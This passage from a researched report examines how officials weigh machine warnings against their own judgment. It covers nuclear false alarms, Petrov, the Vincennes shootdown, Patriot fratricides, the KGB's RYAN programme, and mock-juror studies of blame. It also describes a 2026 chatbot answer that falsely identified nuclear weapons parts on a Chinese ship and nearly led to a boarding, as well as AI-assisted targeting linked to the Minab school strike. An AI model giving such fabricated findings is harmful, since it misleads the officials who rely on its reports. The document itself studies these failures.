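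Ferguson proposed a similar measure to the committee, a duty to consider serious warnings at the highest ministerial level. Chapman said this could be good if the government used it judiciously in high-stakes cases. If such a duty had applied in April 2024, when the lab reported the burnt villages, a minister would have had to record a choice 18 months before the city fell. The duty could not have made that minister confront the UAE, but Parliament would now know which minister to question about the choice.

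The American experience suggests that procedures guarantee little. Raymond described US reforms after the Rwandan genocide, including a formal atrocity alert, a channel for officials to send dissent outside the chain of command, and a manual of military responses. US law also makes the secretary of state responsible for deciding whether atrocities have occurred. In January 2025 the secretary determined that the RSF had committed genocide in Sudan, but El Fasher still fell nine months later.

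A trigger would also give officials a reason to keep a warning just below the threshold. In remarks published by Westminster Brief, a speaker in the House of Lords cited reports that, according to a whistleblower, Foreign Office officials had removed a warning of possible genocide from a risk assessment on Sudan. If so, they removed it even though the word triggered no automatic response. A model's published probability is harder to edit than a sentence in an assessment. That is one good argument for including it in the trigger, provided that an analyst can also call the meeting when the model has missed something.

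The UK has not adopted a duty to consider. On 3 December 2026, the Foreign Office was still reviewing the Standing Group's report and had not decided whether to take further action, according to UK Parliament's *Crimes against Humanity* (2026).

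## Cases in which people overrode the machine

Governments had more than two years to act on the warnings about El Fasher, but officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes to judge a warning. On several occasions they decided that their computers were wrong. The American cases are the best documented, because the US government has since released the memos in which its defence secretary explained them to the president.

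### A test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, a mass Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attack from air and space. It included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The attack was a simulation that NORAD was using to test its computers, and it had somehow got into the live warning system. The same picture went to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

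Officers there could also see data directly from the satellites and radars. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that they noticed contradictions within a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had picked up no missiles from submarines. Officers on an emergency conference call judged the warning false in less than six minutes. NORAD still launched ten fighters, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

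Accounts differ on how sure anyone was that the alarm was false. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that December that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm. But according to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an attack was under way. Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, while Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had better information than Kimball, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

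The false alarm led to changes in equipment and procedures. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the false alarm, it got a test facility away from its headquarters. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that the cause might have been a person, a computer or both, which left nobody in particular to blame.

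### Missiles from a faulty chip

A 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, told the Senate's armed services committee that the chip had randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its officers could not see what the other command posts saw.

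At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, many more. Within about two minutes the duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display began to show missiles too. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's memo to Carter, mentions 220 missiles that had supposedly already hit their targets. The officers in the Pentagon had good reason to doubt this.

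According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers disbelieved the numbers because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The defence secretary wrote in *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) that the right people had recognised the error within two to three minutes.

Even so, the incident lasted 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a routine conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater say he raised it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) reconstructed the night minute by minute and finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had assessed the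 data as false nine minutes earlier. The conference also set off other procedures, and by Hart and Goldwater's account, a flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings reappeared. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert, although NORAD had said immediately that it had no confidence in the displays.

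SAC's instructions at the time were to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack, because bombers caught on the ground would be lost. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent. SAC therefore started the engines but rejected the alarm as a reason to do anything more. Starting engines takes little effort and is easy to undo, so under the cost-loss rule a very doubtful alarm can justify it. Afterwards, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first, and NORAD got a screen that showed what it was sending out. The memos and the Senate report describe these changes but mention no reward or penalty for any of the officers.

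A false alarm may also have come within a minute of reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that a military aide, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked for confirmation before calling Carter, and in the next call the reported number rose to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. Kimball's date better fits the numbers on SAC's display. Brzezinski could not see any sensor data himself, so he could only ask for a second source and wait.

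### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov had less evidence than the Americans. The word "launch" appeared on his screen, and the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". It then reported four more missiles. He told BBC News that radar operators had registered no missiles, but the rules required the decision to be based on the computer readouts.

He had two other reasons for doubt. He expected a first strike by the United States to involve hundreds of missiles, and he told a reporter in 2004, in a profile carried by the Sun Journal, that five made no sense. The alert had also passed all 28 or 29 checks required to confirm a target, and he was not sure that was possible in the circumstances.

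Petrov was also better able than most duty officers to judge how likely the warning system was to fail. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system, which the military had put into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

No rule limited how long Stanislav Petrov could consider the satellite warning of a US missile attack in 1983, but Soviet leaders would have had only about 12 minutes to wake up, take in his report and decide. He phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Thirty years later he put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. If he thought so that night, he firmly told his superiors there was no attack while believing there might well be one. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

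It is less clear that he saved the world. BBC News states that Soviet protocol called for retaliation. An earlier post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) argues instead that the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and then retaliate, not to launch as soon as its warning system detected missiles. If so, a report of five missiles would have caused great alarm, but not necessarily a war.

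Petrov's own account does not go as far as the many retellings in which the Soviet military punished him for disobedience. According to a press article in the National Security Archive's collection, his superiors first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly. He received a reprimand for failing to keep his logbook during the alarm. The Sun Journal profile reports that the military refused him further promotion, but that he kept working command shifts and said no one had persecuted him. In 1984 he moved to a technical division that worked on satellites. The logbook may have been a pretext for the reprimand, since a military panel had found many other faults in the system and treating Petrov as a hero would have drawn attention to them. The panel blamed the technicians in Moldova who had assembled the computers.

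### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane by radar and picked up its identification signals. The crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. The captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

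Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis had worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing. US Navy investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found the same in the ship's recordings. They thought the sailor who reported a military signal had probably picked up an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. They attributed the reports of a descent to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

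That expectation had some basis, since intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The crew of the Vincennes acted against Aegis's data without realising it, unlike the soldiers in the Israeli experiments who distrusted a targeting aid. The displays contributed because they showed altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare one reading with the next to see whether the plane was climbing. Navy training also stressed that the equipment could fail. A 1991 manual, quoted by Kahn and her co-authors, instructed crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if they had little time and no correct identification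 signal from it.

Fogarty recommended no punishment for Rogers, who had acted on what his crew told him. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, declined to give another of the ship's officers even a letter of censure. Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability.

### Signals on the night before 7 October 2023

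The crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft in 1988, whereas Israeli officers in October 2023 had signs of a real attack and attributed them to other causes.

In the hours before Hamas attacked, Israeli intelligence detected that people in Gaza had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would work inside Israel. The military's inquiries, published in early 2025, list this as one of several signs of unusual activity that night. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, discussed the signs by phone with senior officers at about 4 a.m. They thought Hamas was more likely to be holding an exercise or taking a defensive measure than preparing to attack. They asked for more information and planned to look again later in the morning. They also worried that visible preparations would reveal how Israel was collecting its intelligence. The attack began at about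 6:30 a.m. and killed about 1,200 people.

These signals were technical data, but no computer had combined them into a warning that an attack was likely, so analysts had to decide what they meant. Hamas had activated such cards on earlier nights without attacking, so an innocent explanation had been right before.

Two better-known warnings came from soldiers and a document rather than a machine. Soldiers who watched the border on camera, most of them young women, had reported Hamas training and other suspicious activity for months. The cameras supplied the pictures, but the soldiers gave the warning. The document was a Hamas plan for a mass assault, which Israeli intelligence had obtained more than a year earlier and judged beyond the group's abilities. Counting these with the SIM cards as machine warnings that Israel ignored would misdescribe the failure. Whether such signs amount to a warning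 in law is a separate question.

The head of military intelligence, Aharon Haliva, resigned in 2024. Halevi announced his own resignation in January 2025 and accepted responsibility for the military's failure.

### Evidence, time and plausibility

The officers who were right had evidence from a source that did not share the machine's fault. Hart and Goldwater call this use of separate sources a fundamental feature of the American system. They note that satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor while radars track the missile itself, so one error is unlikely to affect both. A second screen fed by the same computer would have been much less useful. If the chip had sent every command post the same number, the officers would have lost one of their three clues.

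Independent evidence helps only if it reaches the person who decides. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same airliner as the Vincennes and had judged it no threat, but his judgment did not change what Rogers did.

Extra time matters less than one might expect, because people mostly go over what they already believe unless new evidence arrives. In November 1979, American officers noticed contradictions within a minute, while the Israeli officers had hours and still reached the wrong conclusion.

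Plausibility alone is a poor guide. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and the Israeli officers reasoned that Hamas would not start a war it could not win. Both inferences must have seemed sensible at the time, but only Petrov's was right. His was perhaps safer, because it concerned what a large attack would look like on a screen, while theirs concerned what an enemy wanted. But an enemy who knew that the other side expected a large attack could have started with five missiles.

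Political tension can also affect how plausible an alarm seems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes officers' scepticism in 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. Tension was high when Petrov received his alarm. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, note that the United States was openly planning to deploy new missiles in Europe.

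SAC could guard against a real attack by starting its bombers' engines. Israel could have put the troops near Gaza on higher alert before dawn, though that risked exposing a source. Rogers had no equally safe choice, because his crew could have died if he had held fire against a real attacker.

### The cases nobody remembers

No nuclear attack has ever followed one of these alarms, so everyone who dismissed one turned out to be right. The NORAD and Petrov cases therefore don't show that experienced people should trust their doubts. After 50 false alarms, an officer who checks the radars every time and one who never believes the computer would have the same perfect record, and only a real attack would show the difference. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem in 1980, when they asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that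 repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

An override that ended well may also have depended on luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He thinks officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the system badly.

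Ordinary cases are rarely written about. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings, or about seven a day, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four went on to a threat assessment conference. One of those four was about real missiles that the Soviet Union had launched from submarines as part of troop training. In the great majority of all these conferences, officers looked at the data and agreed that there was no threat.

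NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications equipment produced false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded the incidents before June 1980. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. Cases in which people correctly accept a machine's output are even less visible, because a watch officer who trusts a screen showing no warnings is usually right and leaves historians no incident to write about.

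Nobody can work out from the famous cases how often overriding a machine is wise. The Vincennes case is famous because 290 people died. If the airliner had turned away a minute earlier, the ship's crew would still have made the same mistake about its altitude, but probably nobody would have checked the recordings.

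## Cases in which people acted on a wrong machine output

Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, who misread correct data, the officers who prepared to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 correctly understood a false report.

### A chatbot and a cargo manifest

A special operations analyst had asked the chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest, and its answer falsely identified nuclear weapons parts. According to Ynet, the answer combined public information with classified signals intelligence. Officials examined the evidence only shortly before the planned boarding, when military aircraft were already in the air.

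Everything known about the incident comes from people CNN did not name. Four sources told Lillis and Cohen about the plan to intercept the ship. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four described the preparations for boarding, and one of those two and another source described the aircraft. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is partly a guess about what China would have done.

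No official account exists to compare with theirs. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). It is also unclear where the analyst worked. Ynet reports that the analyst worked at Special Operations Command and used information from its Pacific command, while three senators later wrote that the Pacific command had distributed the report.

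It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. CNN also could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real entry. A misreading is quite possible, because some industrial equipment has both nuclear and ordinary uses. The difference affects how to design a check, since a clerk with the manifest could catch an invented item, but only someone who knows the equipment could catch a misreading.

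Nobody has said publicly why officials took a closer look. If the military always reviews the evidence before a boarding, the procedure worked, though very late, but if officials looked only because one officer felt uneasy, the next false report may not be caught. Schuler cites CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

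### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it. The next day the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica points out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

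Casualty figures differ. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead and Michigan Public (2026) at least 165 civilians. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 children had died. Bloomberg's figure is a minimum, so it does not contradict the Iranian count.

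The school stood within a Revolutionary Guard compound that American planners had probably put on their target list long before the war. Satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance added since then, and public sources, including business listings, mentioned the school. Military experts told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people would have reviewed the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt the target list entry. One analyst did record that the site was a school, but The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed the note.

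Cohen writes that critical databases also carried more general warnings to users that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Minab is therefore also a case of an override, because the commanders deferred to the database entry but overrode the warning that came with it.

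Haste is harder to defend when the target is a compound, which cannot move, although the people inside might have left once the war began. The number of targets was a bigger obstacle to checking. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At ten minutes each, basic searches on 1,000 targets would take about 170 hours, or one working day for some 20 analysts. A proper comparison of satellite images would take longer, but even a basic search might have found this school.

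### What part AI played

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven, a Palantir program, combines satellite images, radar and other data on one screen. It also takes in document summaries from language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

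That does not prove that Maven picked the school. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list, and said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) in March also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. By September the official explanation had apparently changed. Erfan, citing Bloomberg, writes that an unreleased Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

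Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

These accounts may be compatible. People could have left the school out of the database, and Maven could have processed the bad entry as designed. The software may still have contributed by letting a small staff approve many more targets than they could examine. In that case, Palantir could be right about its product and the reviewers could be right about how the military used it. This is only the most likely reading of leaks from people who may have had their own reasons to talk.

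The shortage of staff is better documented. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Crow and Warren's letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cites a May 2026 evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general that described staff losses in the programme meant to prevent civilian deaths.

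*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed 10 civilians in 2021. The comparison shows that the military could make this kind of mistake long before it could blame Maven.

### An inquiry without a published result

Within a week of the strike on Minab, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, normally examine all the available intelligence, but Cohen found that nobody had ordered this by early July. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control". A US official said instead that a separate investigation by a general from outside the responsible command had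 replaced the third stage.

In April, the general submitted a report to US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. The command kept it and let only a few officers see what the people involved had said in interviews. According to the US official, the case needed more work because the failures went back years. But the restriction also kept the lessons from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

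In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump said that month that he doubted there could be a conclusive report. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, though it had been nearly finished for months (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, relaying Bloomberg). The Pentagon still had not released it by 26 November, Newsweek reported.

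In September, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They asked that inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, get unrestricted access to investigate both Minab and the ship. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the senators' statement relied on public reports and did not independently establish the failures.

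The senators also asked the investigators to look for other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting that the government had not disclosed. This may be the most useful request in the letter, because we can't estimate how often such errors happen from two incidents that reached the press or from the experiments on automation bias.

As of early December 2026, no inspector general appears to have announced an investigation or a finding in response. In October, Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February, the month of the strike (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

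### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

Governments published much more about two errors in 2003 involving the Patriot, an American air defence system. Its computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can launch missiles at them. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

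The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Allied aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query to identify them as friendly. The Tornado gave no answer that the battery recognised, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery also lacked one set of codes.

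The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and little of that training covered how to recognise false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

White's aircraft appeared as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery had its computer set to fire automatically but kept its launchers on standby as a precaution. When officers saw the supposed missile, they ordered the launchers made ready in case they needed them. The computer fired at once. The officers had meant to decide later whether to fire and did not realise that their order would let the computer fire immediately.

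In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system's performance. The system had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, destroying eight and probably the ninth. Over the same period, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,500 for each missile. The Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, about one for every 20,000 missions. Three people died despite this low error rate because flights so far outnumbered real missiles.

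The board also found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, and that exercises had revealed the problem years before the war. It recommended more human control over the system's main actions, which would help only if the operators had the skill to exercise it. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, argued in 2017 that crews had learned drills by rote, and that people are bad at supervising a machine when they almost never have to intervene.

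A similar failure happened on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. A data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had gone down for about three hours that evening, and two returning jets showed up as "unknown". According to Air Force Times (2025), investigators partly blamed a false belief that the link and the identification equipment were working. A check that fails unnoticed can be worse than no check, because the crew treats the missing signal as evidence of an enemy.

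### The KGB's search for signs of a first strike

In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, ordered Soviet intelligence to watch for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme took its name, RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet leaders did not want to repeat the mistake of Stalin, who had ignored many warnings of the German invasion in June 1941.

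The effort included a computer model. An American intelligence advisory board described it in a secret 1990 report, which the US government released in 2015. The KGB fed the model about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and the model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The KGB's experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 percent and dangerously weak at 40 percent. By 1984 the figure was about 45 percent.

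The model measured the balance of power, so its output was a warning of war only if one assumed that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. Nobody could test that assumption. The model was based on experience from the Second World War and after, a period in which no superpower launched a nuclear first strike against another.

The other part was a list of signs for KGB officers abroad to report. In London they were to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to watch for drives to collect blood. Most of these things also happen in peacetime. A sign is evidence of a coming attack only to the extent that it is more common before an attack than at other times:

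odds of attack after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the sign if not)

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and a ministry's windows are lit late on 90 percent of nights before an attack and 60 percent of ordinary nights. Lit windows are then 1.5 times as likely before an attack, so seeing them raises the chance to only about 1.5 in 1,000. Ten signs of the same strength would raise it to more than 5 percent if they were independent, but they aren't, because a budget crisis can fill the ministry's car park as well as keep its lights on. Someone who counts ten effects of the same crisis as ten separate clues will greatly overestimate the risk of an attack.

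Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that officers who did not believe an attack was coming still reported the signs Moscow had asked for, since leaving them out could look like negligence. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. It did not push as hard for signs that NATO was not preparing to attack.

In November 1983 NATO held an exercise, Able Archer, in which its staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The American board concluded in 1990 that the Soviet fear had been real and that the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever seriously expected an attack that month. The computer model's contribution is even less certain, because leaders who already feared an attack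 had ordered the search.

### The checks that existed

Each of the four cases had at least one check that could have caught the error.

| Case | Route to the error | Check | Did it work? | Who answered for the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot's false finding | A closer look at the evidence before boarding | Yes, just in time | Nobody in public so far |
| Minab, 2026 | Old data about a target | Database warnings and a final human review | No | Nobody in public so far |
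| Patriot, 2003 | Aircraft classified as missiles | Identification signals and human operators | No, twice | No named individual, though inquiries published causes |
| RYAN, from 1981 | Signs chosen to fit a fear of attack | The judgment of KGB officers abroad | Hardly, because they kept their doubts out of reports | Nobody |

The officials who stopped the boarding were able to do so because they checked the evidence behind the report. Reviewers at Minab apparently relied on the same outdated information that had been used to select the target, so even a careful reviewer could have approved it. A KGB analyst in Moscow who compared reports from several capitals would have found that they agreed, because all the officers had received similar lists.

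RYAN's managers had access to better evidence. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy inside NATO's headquarters, later said he had reported that the alliance was not preparing to attack. If his account is accurate, his access to NATO's plans made him a far better source than observations of car parks. But the programme continued until 1991. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran Soviet foreign intelligence for most of that time, became head of the whole KGB in 1988.

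What happens when nobody intervenes also matters. At Minab, the target stayed on the list unless someone removed it, and commanders could proceed despite the warnings. The Patriot that killed White would fire unless someone stopped it. The military could reverse this default for fixed targets by dropping any entry with old data from the list until a named officer has looked at a recent image and restored it. This would slow the first day of a war, but it would also give investigators a name, a time and the image the officer saw. A Patriot crew facing a real missile has no time for this procedure, so its commanders have to make the equivalent choice beforehand, when they set the classification criteria and decide whether the computer may fire by itself.

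## Who is blamed, and how the prospect of blame changes decisions

A named officer who restores a target to the list knows they will be the first person investigators call if the strike goes wrong. That prospect may lead the officer to study the image more carefully, or to leave the target off the list regardless of what the image shows. The choice depends largely on which mistakes the officer expects others to punish. Most experiments on this question come from medicine, where doctors already use software that can contradict them.

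### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 people a hypothetical malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They published the results in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. People thought the radiologist was more at fault if an AI had found the abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein warned that such a radiologist could end up worse off than one who made the same mistake without AI.

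The mock jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had agreed that the scan was clear. They were also more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong, as Penn State reports. An official who dismissed a conflict warning could likewise cite the system's error rate in their defence. In the hypothetical system that watches 200 countries, 86 percent of alarms are false, and doubting one looks much less careless to an inquiry that knows this. The inquiry should also ask whether the official knew the figure before deciding or learned it afterwards.

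In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, nearly 300 mock jurors considered the case of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and whose patient suffered irreversible brain damage (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). Nearly 75 percent found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it twice. Perhaps the second reading persuaded jurors that the radiologist had exercised independent judgment. The medical news site AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

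Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested legal scholars' claim that doctors risk liability by following AI advice to give nonstandard care. They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of standard or nonstandard care. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. But rejecting advice to give nonstandard care, and giving standard care instead, did not reduce the risk.

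Acting on a warning of attack usually means doing something unusual, such as evacuating a base. If these results apply to the military, a commander who keeps to the normal routine against the machine's advice can't count on the routine as a defence against blame.

It is doubtful that the results of these mock-juror experiments apply to warnings of conflict. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, and the bleed is either there or not, so the experiments resemble a sensor alarm or a disputed cargo manifest more than a forecast of violence. Mock jurors also read a short case, while a parliamentary inquiry may hear months of evidence and divide along party lines.

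The radiology cases also cover only one kind of mistake, in which the radiologist missed something real. Jurors did not judge a radiologist who sent a healthy patient for surgery because of a false alarm from the AI. The experiments therefore suggest that a machine's warning increases the blame for doing nothing, but they do not measure the blame for acting when nothing was wrong.

### A judge and a drunk driver

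No published experiment appears to have tested how people judge a head of government or a military commander who followed or overrode an AI. The closest, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy's *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who either agreed with the advice or overrode it.

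In the first two samples, with about 2,800 people in total, people blamed a judge who had advice from an algorithm slightly more than a judge who had no advice. Blame was higher by 9 percent of the scale when the judge had followed the algorithm and by 6 percent when the judge had overridden it. Ethicists had feared that a judge could avoid blame by agreeing with an algorithm and would suffer for disagreeing. People did blame the algorithm for a bad recommendation, but they did not blame the judge any less. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect, and none of this changed how likely people were to vote for the judge.

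These effects were small, and in a third sample of 1,423 people they were no longer statistically significant. In that sample, when the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts assigned about 33 percent more blame than people with the least. Some respondents felt that a judge who accepted the advice had given up a duty to think independently, and one wrote of judges that "they hold the office".

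So a minister who tells voters "the model told me to" will probably not satisfy them. These results are harder to reconcile with those from radiology, where agreeing with the AI did reduce blame. One possible reason is that the AI's finding shows the radiologist could have seen something on the scan, while nobody in a courtroom can see what a driver will do next year. If so, the public would judge an officer who dismissed a correct sensor alarm more harshly than a minister who dismissed a forecast. This is a guess, and the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

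The judge's mistake was also always a miss. Nobody read about a judge who jailed a harmless driver on a computer's advice.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in accidents with automated systems, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by folding up in a crash.

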